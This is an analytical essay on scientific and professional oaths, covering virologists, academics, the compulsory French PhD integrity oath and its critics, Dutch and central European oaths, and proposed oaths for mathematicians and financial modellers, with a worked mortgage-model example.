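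Wain-Hobson called his promise a low bar, but "may harm" is much stricter than the Student Pugwash pledge's "intended to harm". Taken literally, it could rule out developing a weedkiller or giving mice a disease to test a vaccine. It also doesn't clearly cover the research he most wanted to stop. A virologist who makes bird flu more transmissible usually wants to learn how to prevent a pandemic, and could say that this *purpose* harms nobody, even if the virus might escape. A promise not to make dangerous viruses more transmissible would have been easier to apply, though Wain-Hobson deliberately avoided listing kinds of research.

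Wain-Hobson's second promise is better because it names a definite act and the student does not have to decide alone whether a project is too dangerous. It would work only if the staff knew what to do with the warning. Besides the oath, he wanted the US Congress to pass a bill on reviewing risky research.

Wain-Hobson proposed a second version for research contracts, in which scientists would take their concerns to the funder. Everyone involved in the grant would sign it, including laboratory heads, who may have finished their PhDs 40 years earlier. This is an advantage over the student oaths, because laboratory heads usually decide which experiments to do. A funder can also refuse to pay someone who breaks a contract.

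### Oaths for university teachers

Other writers have proposed oaths for established academics. The British educator Eric Ashby made an early appeal for one in the late 1960s. Henry Rosovsky of Harvard later observed, in *Standards of Professional Conduct and the Academy*, that professors have standards as researchers but no widely accepted ones as teachers and members of a university.

David Watson, a professor of higher education, proposed "10 commandments" in 2007, though he addressed them to institutions and did not ask anyone to swear to them. *The sector shalt be free, fair and never satisfied* (Grove, 2012) reports his 2012 version, which begins with striving to tell the truth and taking care to establish it. Other commandments are to be fair, keep promises, respect students, colleagues and "especially your opponents", and do no harm, by which he meant not exploiting people or the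 environment.

Geoff Sharrock of the University of Melbourne wrote two oaths, one for scholars and one for university managers. *I swear I am just doing my job* (Attwood, 2010) prints both. Scholars promise, among other things, to teach well, to declare conflicts of interest and to disclose "the evidence, methods and contributions relied on in my work". A supervisor who had sworn this could not honestly hide data. Managers promise to obey laws and contracts, to report accurately on their institution's performance and to be entrepreneurial. Sharrock hoped the two lists would help scholars and managers negotiate by showing that many of their conflicts come from legitimate differences in values.

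Peodair Leihy, a doctoral student at the same university, thought the idea came from academics' anxiety about their status. *'Hippocratic' oath for academy could well do harm, swears scholar* (Grove, 2011) summarises his case. He argued that academics follow a calling and are not a profession like medicine, and that an oath would only inspire "lip service". He also pointed to the history of oaths in universities, including the American loyalty oaths and the allegiance to the Church of England that British universities required until 1871. That comparison is hardly fair to Sharrock, whose oath has scholars promise to change their minds when the evidence changes. Sharrock replied that scholars often take public stands on principle, which is hard to do credibly if the public can't tell that they have principles of their own.

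In *Do we need a Hippocratic oath for academics?* (2017), Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described senior academics who demand to be named as authors of papers to which they contributed nothing. One junior academic told her that an eminent boss had often replaced the junior's name with his own. She thought better rules would not solve this, because the people responsible knew what they were doing. A voluntary oath might make academics take such behaviour more seriously, but she worried that it could also become a "moral curtain" for bullies to hide behind, and she did not claim to know which was more likely. One reader suggested adding "I will not sleep with my students", which resembles the original Hippocratic promise not to have sex with people in the houses a physician visited.

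## Doctoral oaths required by law

The French parliament voted to require a doctoral oath. Since 1 January 2023, anyone who earns a French PhD, in any field, has had to promise research integrity in front of the examiners. Toronto and Johns Hopkins, by contrast, have oaths because staff or students there wanted them.

French universities began swearing in their doctors in the Middle Ages, but only the medical faculties kept the custom. Reforms after the student unrest of May 1968 ended gowns and graduation ceremonies at public universities, according to Times Higher Education's *French divided over Hippocratic-style oath for PhD graduates*. New doctors often received their result in an ordinary room with no ceremony.

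### From Serres's oath to the law

The philosopher Michel Serres read out an oath for scientists in 1996, and it appeared the next year in a dictionary of the sciences, according to *Serment doctoral d'intégrité scientifique*, a dossier from the French Office for Research Integrity. The astrophysicist Pierre Léna, who worked on the text with Serres and Nayla Farouki, gives the year as 1998 in LESIA's *An oath during all PhD's defences in France*. The earlier date is probably right, because the dossier links to a video of Serres from 1996.

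*Du serment doctoral d'intégrité scientifique à un serment personnel* (Barsuglia, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reprints the version of the oath from Serres's 2009 book. Scientists swear, as far as it depends on them, not to let their knowledge, inventions or applications serve violence, destruction or death, the growth of misery or ignorance, enslavement or inequality. They swear to devote them instead to people's equality, survival, advancement and freedom. The oath is very demanding, since a chemist who develops a drug that only rich patients can afford may already have served inequality. Serres made taking it voluntary.

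The French parliament made an oath compulsory but did not use his promise. The Senate adopted the requirement on 29 October 2020 as an amendment to a research bill. Pierre Ouzoulias and other members of the Senate's communist group proposed it to make thesis defences more solemn and to spread the principles of research integrity.

The bill became law on 24 December 2020. It requires doctoral candidates to swear at the end of their defence that they will respect the principles and requirements of research integrity, and it leaves the details to the research minister. Sylvie Pommier, who was in charge of doctoral research at Paris-Saclay University and took part in the consultation on the oath, told Times Higher Education that politicians would not have introduced it without the pandemic. She was referring to the controversial work of the Marseille microbiologist Didier Raoult.

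The French Council for Research Integrity (CoFIS), an advisory body, made seven recommendations for a doctoral oath in *Un serment du doctorant en faveur de l'intégrité scientifique* (2022). It wanted a short text that would also suit people who leave academic research, and said the text could be built around four values from the European code of conduct: reliability, honesty, respect and responsibility. It also mentioned doctorate holders' duty to raise the alarm about misconduct. The integrity office then worked on the wording with the Academy of Sciences.

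The minister published the result in an order, the *Arrêté du 26 août 2022 modifiant l'arrêté du 25 mai 2016* (Ministère de l'enseignement supérieur et de la recherche, 2022). Universities had until 31 December to introduce the oath. Five new doctors chose to take it before it became compulsory, according to *Scientific integrity* (Ingenius, 2023).

### What the new doctor promises

At a French defence, the candidate presents the thesis and answers the jury's questions, and the jury then deliberates. If the candidate passes, the president of the jury announces the result and invites the new doctor to take the oath. Université Paris-Saclay's *Doctorat* (2022) allows the oath to be taken in French or English. ED PHF (2023), the management of a doctoral school in Valenciennes, also recommends holding the oath right after the result is announced, as the simplest option.

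The oath takes well under a minute to say. Aix-Marseille Université distributes a practical sheet from its integrity office with an official English version, which opens "In the presence of my peers" and mentions no other witnesses. In the first half, before any promise, the new doctor states that they have carried out demanding research with intellectual rigour, ethical reflection and respect for the principles of research integrity, which is a lie if they invented data for the thesis.

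In the second half of the oath, the doctor promises to keep acting honestly towards knowledge, in their methods and in their results, whatever career they follow. The promise does not mention peace, harm, the environment or the uses of research. The oath mentions ethical reflection only when describing the doctorate, and it omits the duty to raise the alarm.

This makes it almost the opposite of Serres's oath, which does not mention honesty. A chemist who joined a nerve gas laboratory and kept perfect records would break Serres's oath but not the official one. A researcher who exaggerated the casualties of a war to help a disarmament campaign would break the official oath, but could claim to be devoting knowledge to human survival, as Serres asked. According to Barsuglia and colleagues, Serres partly inspired the official text, and one phrase seems to come from him. His oath includes "pour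 ce qui dépend de moi" (as far as it depends on me), and the official one has the same phrase in the future tense, "pour ce qui dépendra de moi".

Carole Chapin and Olivier Le Gall, who both work with the integrity office, explained in L'Actualité chimique (2023) that this phrase is meant to protect people with doctorates who are later pressured to act dishonestly. An engineer whose manager secretly changes her figures after she submits them has not broken her promise, because the change did not depend on her. But an engineer who changes the figures herself on her manager's orders might use the same words as an excuse. The English version instead says "to the greatest of my ability", which concerns how hard she tries rather than what she controls, so it gives her less protection and less of an excuse.

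Boudewijn de Bruin, who studies professional oaths at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, thought the text was too brief and generic to help anyone make an ethical decision, and said that an oath of this kind will achieve "nothing" (Rabesandratana, 2022, *France will require Ph.D.s to take a research ethics oath*). His criticism is too harsh for laboratory work, where secretly excluding a mouse because its data are inconvenient is clearly a breach of integrity in one's methods and results. The criticism is fairer outside research. A physicist who becomes a sales manager presumably must not claim that a product has passed tests that were never run, but the oath gives little help with the more common question of how much to tell a customer who has not asked.

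The oath also comes too late for the student with the mouse, who has not yet sworn it when the supervisor asks for the mouse to disappear. Pommier and others would have preferred an oath earlier in the doctorate. The order partly deals with this through the doctoral charter, which students sign when they first register. Each university must print the oath word for word in its charter. The order also offers a model paragraph that universities may adapt. In it, students promise integrity throughout their doctorate, and supervisors and laboratory heads promise to support them in this. The student could show the supervisor that paragraph, which is probably more useful than an oath still two years away.

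### No profession, no order, no tribunal

French newspapers and universities often compare the doctoral oath to the Hippocratic Oath, but the integrity office considers the comparison inaccurate. Its dossier explains that French physicians swear the Hippocratic Oath on entering one profession, while people with a PhD go into many. Physicians also belong to a professional order, whose tribunal can strike them off for misconduct. PhDs have no such order, so those who behave badly answer to whatever authority governs their jobs. The office therefore insists that this is not an oath "of researchers". A physician who also earns a PhD has to take both oaths.

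Chapin and Le Gall also think the oaths differ in purpose, with the Hippocratic Oath setting rules for a job the physician is about to start and the doctoral oath describing principles the new PhD has already learned from doing research. Half of the doctoral oath is about the past, which fits this view, but its title fits less well because people do not normally need to swear to what they have learned.

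The lecturers' union SNESUP (2022) drew a more hostile conclusion from the same facts. It argued that the Hippocratic Oath has value only because a professional order supervises it, so an oath without an order would create obligations that nobody controls. It feared that these could even lead to people being struck off, but that is unlikely because, without an order, there is no register of PhDs to strike anyone from.

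### What happens to someone who refuses

The president of the jury invites the new doctor to take the oath. Chapin and Le Gall write that the oath is compulsory but that the rules provide no penalty for refusing it.

A candidate who refused the oath would almost certainly still get her degree. Under the order, she takes the oath "en cas d'admission", meaning only if she has passed, so the jury has already made its decision. The law calls the person who swears a "candidate", but the order calls her a "doctor". The order also sets only one condition for awarding the diploma, that she deposit the corrected version of her thesis. A university that wanted to withhold the diploma could point to the word "must" in the law, but it would have trouble explaining why the minister named a different condition and left the oath out.

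A doctor's refusal to take the oath might still be recorded. According to the integrity office's practical sheet, universities enter the oath in the minutes of the defence in whatever way they choose, and Chapin and Le Gall think the minutes should state whether the doctor took it. If a hiring committee later saw the minutes, some members might wonder why she would not promise to be honest. A student who registered after the reform will also have signed a charter containing the oath, so refusing it would mean going back on an earlier agreement.

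The French oath falls between the two kinds that critics in the AAAS debate disliked. Everyone must swear it, but nobody loses a career for declining, so it avoids the worst feature of the American loyalty oaths. It also can't stop a dishonest person, who can simply say the words. Pommier accepted this, telling Times Higher Education: "It's not the way of stopping people who are not honest." She added that symbols still matter.

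The oath is not legally binding, according to the philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy, who directed the integrity office and helped to draft it. But in European Science-Media Hub's *Research integrity is about trust* (2022), she argued that researchers can invoke it when they resist pressure to behave badly. The research-integrity council called the oath primarily symbolic but also "opposable" in the event of misconduct or a scientific controversy. This legal term means that other people can hold the oath against someone who took it, so breaking it might have consequences.

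### The historians' motion

On 3 February 2023, the history section (section 22) of the National Council of Universities (CNU), a body of academics that assesses candidates for university posts, voted unanimously against the oath. CNU's *Motion contre le serment doctoral* (2023) demanded that the government abolish the oath "purely and simply". The motion contains more assertion than argument, but other critics had already supplied some of the missing reasoning.

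One premise is that laws and representative academic bodies already protect research integrity. Christophe Blondel, a physicist at the École Polytechnique, had made a similar point in February 2021 in a union newsletter article titled, in translation, "Oaths in churches, not in labs!" Université Lyon 1's *Atelier d'écriture de serments doctoraux* reprints extracts from the article. Blondel thought it paradoxical that legislators, whose job is to define and punish misconduct, should ask scientists for promises. He also complained that the oath treats new doctors as guilty in advance.

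Chapin and Le Gall reply that the oath is one measure among many and will not solve everything. This is a reasonable answer to the historians, because people can benefit from a reminder of existing rules. It is a weaker answer to Nicolas Charpentier, a materials science student at Paris-Saclay, because a reminder does not reduce the pressure to publish. He had seen that pressure lead to misconduct in China and Singapore, and he wanted universities to change how they evaluate researchers. He told Times Higher Education that the oath let politicians look committed to integrity without doing anything effective.

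The motion's central premise is that the oath introduces "the principle of a moral control" over teaching and research. SNESUP had raised a related worry, that it is hard to define what is good for science or society. This would be a serious objection to Serres's oath, because somebody would have to decide whether a history book increases inequality. The official oath requires only honesty and rigour from doctoral graduates, not that they do good. A historian who quotes documents accurately can meet that standard, however unpopular the conclusions.

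The historians, however, objected to the oath itself as well as its wording. Once the state can demand one promise from every new doctor, a later government might demand another. The minister can already change the wording by order, without a vote in parliament. But the law limits the oath's subject to research integrity, so a promise of loyalty to the government, for example, would need a new law.

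The motion then concludes that moral control threatens academic freedom. The research-integrity council unintentionally strengthened the historians' case by writing that people could hold the oath against a doctor in a scientific *controversy*. Historians often have controversies, and most involve no misconduct. The oath would give opponents in a dispute over colonial history a new way to make it personal, by accusing each other of breaking it. The council would have done better to mention only misconduct. No tribunal would hear such an accusation, so the damage would probably be small, but the accusation could still hurt a scholar.

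The motion's last premise is that the oath threatens the doctorate itself, but the motion does not explain why. SNESUP's version of the argument is that examiners can vouch for the integrity of a thesis they have read, but not for how its author will behave over the next forty years. This would matter if the jury had to certify the promise, but the jury only listens to it, after passing the candidate. The oath's supporters expect it to add to the value of the degree, and Ruphy thinks it does so by making the occasion more formal.

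SNESUP had a better argument that the motion left out. The oath singles out the student, but research is collective, and the integrity of a thesis also depends on the supervisor and the laboratory. The research-integrity council had insisted that responsibility is both individual and collective, and the charter reflects this. But supervisors do not swear the oath, and most current supervisors earned their doctorates before it existed. SNESUP pointed out that universities will for a very long time have some doctors who have taken the oath and others who have not. For years, those who have taken it will mostly be the people with the least power in the laboratory.

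In the motion, the historians also asked legal scholars to challenge the oath in court, urged doctoral schools to resist it, and invited students to refuse both the oath and any amendment adding it to a charter they had already signed. The advice about amendments mattered mainly to students who had begun before September 2022, most of whom will have finished by now. The historians noted that neither the law nor the order requires any mention of the oath in the minutes, the jury's report or the diploma, and they asked colleagues to leave it out of all three. They were right about the order, whose article on the oath does not mention minutes. Leaving the oath out of the records was their most useful request, because an unrecorded refusal cannot count against a graduate who applies for a job.

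### How it works now

The oath remained in place despite these protests. Université de Poitiers' *Guide du-de la Doctorant-e* lists it as the third step on the day of the defence, after the presentation and the deliberation. The documents it then requires do not include a separate certificate of the oath.

According to Léna, the oath reaches more than 10,000 PhDs a year. At that rate, the requirement will have applied to about 40,000 people by the end of 2026, far more than have taken any of the voluntary student oaths at North American graduate schools. The number who have refused is unconfirmed, as is whether every jury asks for the oath. The integrity office planned to present the oath's implementation at a colloquium on 5 June 2026, which would be the natural source for such figures.

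Early opinion was mostly favourable. The national network of doctoral colleges surveyed more than 9,300 doctoral students and 5,500 supervisors, and according to Ingenius, just over 73% of the students and 67% of the supervisors viewed the oath favourably or very favourably. The network announced a special focus on the oath alongside its survey report that December (RNCD, 2023). Ingenius called the findings conclusive, but they cover only people who chose to answer, and the network's president, Pommier, had taken part in the consultation on the oath. The survey does show that the historians' unanimous vote was not typical of French academics.

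Some students liked the oath as a ceremony. Siham Jabrane, a strategic management student at Paris-Saclay, compared it to celebrating a birthday and saw it as a tribute to the scholars who came before her. The American psychologist Howard Gardner argued that the conduct doctoral students see around them matters far more than anything they swear, but that an oath could serve as "a celebration" at the end of an honest training with good mentors.

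A few doctoral schools use the required oath as a teaching exercise. In 2025, Barsuglia and colleagues ran a one-day workshop in Paris and Lyon in which students compared the official oath with those of Serres, Hippocrates and Rotblat, and debated whether scientists are responsible for how other people use their results. Each student then wrote ten sentences about what they valued or felt constrained by in research, and turned them into a personal oath. Students cannot replace the official text with a personal oath, but nothing forbids them from saying one afterwards, and some new doctors have done so.

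The workshop returns to the questions about weapons, harm and the environment that the official text leaves out and, like the Buenos Aires Oath, lets students answer them for themselves. Barsuglia and colleagues quote Jean-Marie Legay's 1994 article on a new Hippocratic oath. Legay is presumably the man who had told the drafters in Buenos Aires that scientists should not adopt one. By then he expected that research into a discovery's implications would one day accompany the discovery.

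### Poland, Hungary and the Netherlands

Ruphy described France as the first country to make an oath compulsory for every new PhD, but her office's dossier lists laws in Poland and Hungary that also require oaths of doctoral students or graduates. France seems to be the first country with a national oath that is devoted to research integrity and worded the same way for all universities. The Polish and Hungarian laws can cover more than integrity.

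Under Poland's 2018 law, people admitted to a doctoral school must swear an oath before they can start their training and acquire the rights of a doctoral student. Someone who refuses therefore cannot become a doctoral student, a consequence that refusal does not have in France. The Polish requirement is close to the compulsory oath that critics of Evers feared, although it controls entry to a course of study rather than a profession.

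Hungarian law requires people who receive a doctorate to take an oath, but universities can adapt its content in their own rules. In 2019, one university's regulations included separate arrangements for international students. A Hungarian university could presumably add a clause about the uses of research, but a French one cannot because the minister has fixed the text. Elsewhere in central Europe, a university may set the oath itself. Before receiving a degree from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, candidates must swear to act with the dignity that it requires, according to the university's *Annex 1 Wording of the matriculation and graduation vows*.

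Dutch universities introduced their oaths without a national law. In March 2012 the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns called for an equivalent of the Hippocratic Oath for PhD graduates. She told the magazine Resource (*I do solemnly swear*, 2012) that the oath should commit researchers to putting scientific truth first and should mention the limits of scientific knowledge. The second idea is unusual and would have suited the pandemic, when scientists often had to advise before the evidence was complete.

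Erasmus University Rotterdam, where Robeyns worked, set up a taskforce on integrity the same year. Its management research institute then tried out a pledge at the end of a compulsory integrity course for new research master's and PhD students (Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Erasmus researchers take a pledge*). Finn Wynstra, a member of the taskforce, asked 37 students by name whether they promised to uphold the principles in the written pledge. No other Dutch university asked this of its students at the time, according to Rotterdam School of Management's *Wij beloven plechtig betrouwbaar te zijn*. The taskforce's final report, *Fostering professionalism and integrity in research* (van Donzel, Dijkstra and Wynstra, 2013), has separate chapters on pledge-taking, training and a game about ethical dilemmas.

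Rotterdam's oath was better timed than France's to prevent misconduct during a doctorate, because students took it just after a course discussing what integrity requires, with their research still ahead of them. Maastricht University also has an oath, but the French dossier presents it as part of an effort to raise the standing of the doctorate, which is closer to the French senators' first aim.

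In Erasmus Magazine's *Concerns for 'perverse impulses' in PhD education*, the Dutch universities' association later cited "the public oath" as an important step towards integrity. Individual universities still acted at different times. The University of Amsterdam changed its ceremony only in September 2024, according to Wolthekker's *Yes, I will adhere to scientific integrity* (2024). After the defence, the supervisor now asks the new doctor to promise to follow the code of conduct for research integrity.

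Amsterdam's promise is made at the same point as the French one and is just as short, but it refers to a written code. This partly answers de Bruin's objection, because a doctor who is unsure what the promise requires can look it up. The code is about research, though, so the promise offers little guidance to a graduate who leaves for a bank or a ministry. The French promise at least commits graduates to integrity in those jobs too.

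## Oaths for mathematicians and financial modellers

A mathematician can keep a promise of research integrity by publishing correct proofs and crediting other people's. It is much harder to promise anything about how people will use those proofs, because a theorem has no fixed use and its first application may come long after its author's death. Leonhard Euler, who died in 1783, could not have made a useful promise about later applications of his theorem on remainders. In 1977 three researchers at MIT used it to build RSA, an encryption method that came to protect much of the internet's traffic. Governments can also use cryptography based on number theory to help with mass surveillance, as the number theorist Michael Harris points out in *Do Mathematicians Have Responsibilities?*

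People who apply mathematics to data usually know more about how their results will be used. William Freeman proposed an oath for statisticians as early as 1952, according to *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?* (Müller, Chiodo and Franklin, 2022). Statisticians who take it promise to seek the truth despite the "clamour of the marketplace" and not to fraudulently select figures to prove a false conclusion. In the same journal issue as Freeman's proposal, James Morton sorted statisticians into three groups and thought nobody needed to worry about the conduct of one of them, the theorists.

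### Davis's proposal

Chandler Davis told a congress on mathematical education in Budapest in the summer of 1988 that he would have liked to describe an international campaign for a mathematicians' pledge, but "I do not know that there is any such campaign". UNESCO published his talk the next year. Davis suggested looking more closely at the supposed harmlessness of pure mathematics, and according to Harris he was thinking mainly of military applications.

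Science for Peace reported that Davis based his oath on the Buenos Aires Oath, but it did not print his version, and his changes to the wording for mathematicians are unconfirmed. A close adaptation would keep the promise to consider the consequences of one's work. A number theorist might not be able to think of any consequences of a theorem, whereas a physicist invited to work on radar can think about bombers. The promise is easier to apply to military employers and grants, because a mathematician can ask who is paying for the work, and why, without predicting how the theorem will be used.

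Few mathematicians took up the idea, and most mathematical societies instead wrote codes about plagiarism and teaching. Most of those who voted in the American Mathematical Society's ballot wanted the society to withhold support from the Star Wars programme, but that is a smaller commitment than promising to think about the consequences of everything one does. Reuben Hersh began a four-page paper on mathematics and ethics in 1990 by assuring readers that he was not going to tell them what to do. James Franklin later recalled that a "sheepish" head of school asked him to teach an ethics course that university policy required.

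### The modellers' oath

The financial crisis produced a more specific text, a manifesto issued on 7 January 2009 by Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, both specialists in mathematical finance. Derman ran the financial engineering programme at Columbia University and was head of risk at an investment firm. The manifesto parodies Marx and Engels. Its preface, which Climateer Investing's *The Financial Modelers' Manifesto* (2009) reproduces, opens with a spectre haunting the markets and describes how familiar valuation models had become unreliable since subprime mortgages collapsed in 2007.

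Derman and Wilmott contrasted finance with physics. Physicists can repeat an experiment and discard a law that fails, and the laws of atomic physics are accurate to more than ten decimal places. Finance deals with what Derman and Wilmott called "the mental world of monetary value", where people need not behave tomorrow as they did yesterday. The oath at the end of Derman and Wilmott (2009), *The Financial Modelers' Manifesto*, has five parts:

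1. Modellers will remember that they did not make the world, and that "it doesn't satisfy my equations".
2. They will use models boldly to estimate value, but will not be "overly impressed by mathematics".
3. They will never sacrifice reality for elegance without explaining why.
4. They will not give users false comfort about a model's accuracy, and will make explicit its "assumptions and oversights".
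5. They accept that what they do could greatly affect the economy and society, often in ways "beyond my comprehension".

The third and fourth promises are the useful ones, because a colleague could check them by reading the model's documentation. The word "oversights" is odd, since modellers can't disclose what they haven't noticed, though they can disclose what they knowingly left out. In the fifth part, modellers acknowledge that their work may do great harm, but the oath doesn't require them to do anything about it.

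The fourth promise also partly addresses the problem of work with no fixed use. Derman had written earlier that "a model will be used in ways its creator never intended", in a passage that Corporate Finance Institute's *Financial Modelers' Manifesto* quotes. Modellers cannot list those uses in advance, but they know most of their assumptions. Stating them clearly helps others judge whether the model suits a new purpose, even after its author has left the bank.

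The oath was well received. The Society of Actuaries reprinted the manifesto in a newsletter that September. In a blog post, CNAS (2010), a Washington think tank, found the oath's humility refreshing and adapted it for people who study war with statistics. Cathy O'Neil, who later called for an oath for data scientists, singled it out for praise in her blog post *Emanuel Derman's Models.Behaving.Badly* (mathbabe, 2011). By then Derman had revised the wording for his book. In the version the CFA Institute printed, the second promise covers models "I or others create", which is an improvement because many people in a bank use models they did not build.

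In World Finance's *Do financial modellers need a Hippocratic Oath?*, a modeller named Hollander says that "we don't have our own hippocratic oath for modelling". In 2002, Jean-Pierre Brans proposed an "Oath of Prometheus" for operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like logistics. The oath committed people to fairness, devotion and honesty, but only 75 researchers had signed it by 2009, which suggests that an oath for modellers might also attract few signatures.

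### Fry's call and a test of the medical oath

Hannah Fry, a mathematician at University College London, called in August 2019 for a much broader oath covering mathematicians, computer engineers and scientists in related fields. They would commit to thinking deeply about possible applications of their work and pursuing only those that at least do no harm to society (Sample, 2019, *Maths and tech specialists need Hippocratic oath, says academic*). Fry also wanted teaching to change, saying that medical students learn about ethics from the first day but that in mathematics "it's a bolt-on at best".

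Zona-M's *NO, it's not maths and tech specialists who need Hippocratic Oath* (2019) agreed that the training was overdue, but objected that "no harm to society" means different things in different places. The blogger also thought the oath was aimed at the wrong people, and included photographs of political leaders in the post. The first objection is better, because a mathematician who improves a government's surveillance system may sincerely think it protects society.

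Müller and colleagues tested the idea more carefully in 2022. They went clause by clause through a modern medical oath, written by Louis Lasagna in 1964 and used at about a third of American medical schools, to see what a mathematician could promise instead.

Some clauses of Lasagna's oath for doctors also suit mathematicians, such as the promise to admit ignorance and call in colleagues. Early in the Covid pandemic, mathematicians modelled how the virus would spread in care homes without consulting anyone from the homes. They overestimated how well the homes were shielded from the rest of society, and their models failed to predict the outbreaks. The doctor's promise to avoid overtreatment could become a promise not to use more mathematics than a problem needs.

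Other clauses do not transfer to mathematics. Lasagna's oath is a covenant with a profession, but most mathematical societies do not accredit anyone, and a mathematics graduate may work as an analyst or software engineer. It is also unclear who a mathematician's patient would be. A mathematician who improves a search engine affects the people who search, the advertisers, the people who see the advertisements and the employer, and these groups often want different things. J. W. Lott avoided this difficulty when he proposed an oath for mathematics teachers in 2004, because pupils take the place of patients.

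Müller and colleagues concluded that an oath alone would not be enough. They described the medical oath as "an easy-to-remember reminder" of a system that includes training, detailed standards and the power to expel people, and mathematics has no such system. They recommended four steps, starting with the quickest:

1. Universities and companies that employ mathematicians should put ethics into their mission statements.
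2. Mathematical societies should call for separate ethics courses in all accredited mathematics degrees, and for ethical examples in ordinary mathematics teaching.
3. The societies should sponsor an international code of ethics that puts the public interest first and treats pure and applied work differently.
4. They should investigate complaints of unethical conduct and publish the results of those they uphold.

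The fourth step is the most important because the paper admits that a code, like an oath, would be unenforceable for now, but published findings could damage a reputation even without legal force. Mission statements look weaker because a bank that writes its own can leave out whatever would cost it money. Müller and colleagues liked them partly because they would reflect the ethics of the people inside the institution, which was their answer to the question "Whose ethics?"

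### A mortgage model that fails

Suppose a bank asks an analyst to assess an investment backed by 100 mortgages. Each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting, and the investment loses money only if more than 20 default. The analyst assumes that borrowers default independently, and says so on page 40 of the documentation. On that assumption, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. The bank sells the investment to a pension fund as practically riskless.

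But a fall in house prices affects all the borrowers at once. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a slump in which each borrower has a 32% chance of defaulting, and that otherwise the chance is 2%. The average is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%), so the analyst's figure for a single borrower is correct. In a slump, though, about 32 borrowers default and the investment almost certainly loses money. The real chance of a loss is therefore about one in ten, and in this case the slump happens and the pension fund loses its money.

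The analyst did not select figures to deceive anyone, and so did not clearly violate Freeman's oath for statisticians. The Buenos Aires wording that Davis started from is no stricter on an analyst who sincerely believed such investments made mortgages cheaper for families.

The modellers' oath fits the case much better. Assuming that borrowers default independently makes the calculation easy, so the analyst has sacrificed reality for elegance and owes the users an explanation. Derman described this kind of failure in a Frankfurt speech covered by the news report *Derman* (2009), saying that before the crisis the modelling of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from pools of loans, had become "a dark secret love of inappropriate mathematical elegance". The analyst did make the assumption explicit, but a figure of one in 50 million with a caveat on page 40 gives false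 comfort. To keep the oath, the analyst should have put the assumption next to the figure and shown how much the answer changes if borrowers default together.

Even then, the oath protects only "the people who use my model". The bank's traders use it, but the pension fund may see only the price. The oath does not require the analyst to warn the fund, or to withhold the model if the traders delete the warning.

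Fry's promise would cover the pension fund because it concerns harm to society. The analyst would have to think about who might buy the investment and stop if the sale would do harm. But on a literal reading, even a careful analyst breaks the promise if an unforeseeable disaster makes the model fail. The legal duty of care, which Müller and colleagues used as a guide for their code, is more reasonable. It covers reasonably foreseeable harm, including to people affected indirectly, and failing to think about it is no excuse. House prices have fallen before, so the analyst should have asked someone who studies them.

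Actuaries, who traditionally calculated life insurance rates, are the only mathematicians with a full system for enforcing their professional duties. In the mid-nineteenth century, new insurance firms could collect premiums for years on extravagant promises and then go broke. The British parliament regulated the industry and left much of the regulation to the actuarial profession, which now licenses and disciplines its members. A pension fund with a complaint about an analyst could take it to the profession if the analyst were an actuary, whether or not the analyst had sworn an oath.

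### Should pure mathematicians swear anything?

Most pure mathematics has no obvious use, unlike mortgage models. Hersh thought the ethical component of pure research was "very small". Kossak went further in *Is There Ethics in Mathematics?* (2025) and argued that mathematics raises no ethical issues that general ethics does not already cover. He also thought that people learn to behave well from role models, not courses. His own included Janusz Onyszkiewicz, who taught him logic in Warsaw and spent a year interned for his work with the Solidarity movement.

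Two points together make a good case against an oath for mathematicians. A promise to consider a theorem's consequences gives no guidance if nobody can foresee them. And if a mathematician later takes a job with an arms company, the ordinary duties of a citizen apply, and a special oath adds nothing to them.

Müller and colleagues' partial reply is that work is pure or applied because of its purpose, not its subject. A number theorist who joins an intelligence agency is doing applied mathematics, even if the theorems look the same as before. An oath could therefore cover the jobs and projects that mathematicians accept, rather than their theorems. Kossak could answer that this is still general ethics, but doctors' duties are also general ethics applied to particular situations, which people may need help to recognise.

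Some results in pure mathematics also have consequences that anyone in the field could foresee. If a number theorist found a fast way to factor large numbers, for example, criminals could use it to break RSA encryption within days of publication. The number theorist would therefore have good reason to warn the people who run secure systems before publishing. A promise to give such warnings would apply to few cases, but it would tell mathematicians what to do in them.

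Mathematicians also weaken the claim that their work is useless when they apply for grants. In a lecture on whether mathematics is neutral, Harris showed a 2017 grant proposal that promoted number theory for its "increasingly important applications to cryptography". Mathematicians who cite these applications to win a grant can hardly say afterwards that they have no responsibility for them.

Another problem with the text Davis started from is that it requires scientists to believe their research benefits society, not merely that it does no harm. Franklin (1991), in *Ethics of Mathematics*, argued that Hersh had missed the biggest ethical question in pure mathematics, which is whether so many of the world's best thinkers should spend their lives on it. He thought they could not justify it unless their theorems were as valuable as, say, medical discoveries. A mathematician who agreed with him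 and doubted the theorems' value would have to give up pure mathematics to keep the oath. Few would accept that, so an oath for pure mathematicians should probably ask them to avoid foreseeable harm but not require them to be useful.

### Codes and courses instead

No mathematical society seems to have adopted an oath. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) repeats that mathematics lacks one, and calls an oath "necessary, but not sufficient". He suspects that doctors swear an oath because they are already ethical, rather than becoming ethical by swearing it. He thinks mathematicians first need training, codes and incentives, and that an oath could become "a natural final step" in a generation or two. But if mathematicians already take ethics seriously by then, it is hard to see why an oath would be necessary.

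Existing codes differ in how much they address the effects of mathematics. Britain's Royal Statistical Society gives its members an "overriding responsibility to the public good", which their duties to employers can never override. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines mostly concern professional practice. Michael Pearson, writing as executive director of the Mathematical Association of America, thought they rested on the implicit assumption that doing mathematics is good or at least neutral.

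Chiodo has put most of his effort into teaching. In October 2015, before a careers fair, he gave his students at Cambridge a nine-minute talk about who they might be giving powerful tools to. They applauded, and some told him they had never heard a faculty member discuss ethics seriously. The following year he began a lecture course, which now has eight lectures. A student society hosts it, attendance is voluntary and there is no exam. Cambridge students can therefore still take a mathematics degree without the ethics course that he and his colleagues recommended for everyone.

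## Oaths for programmers, data scientists and AI developers

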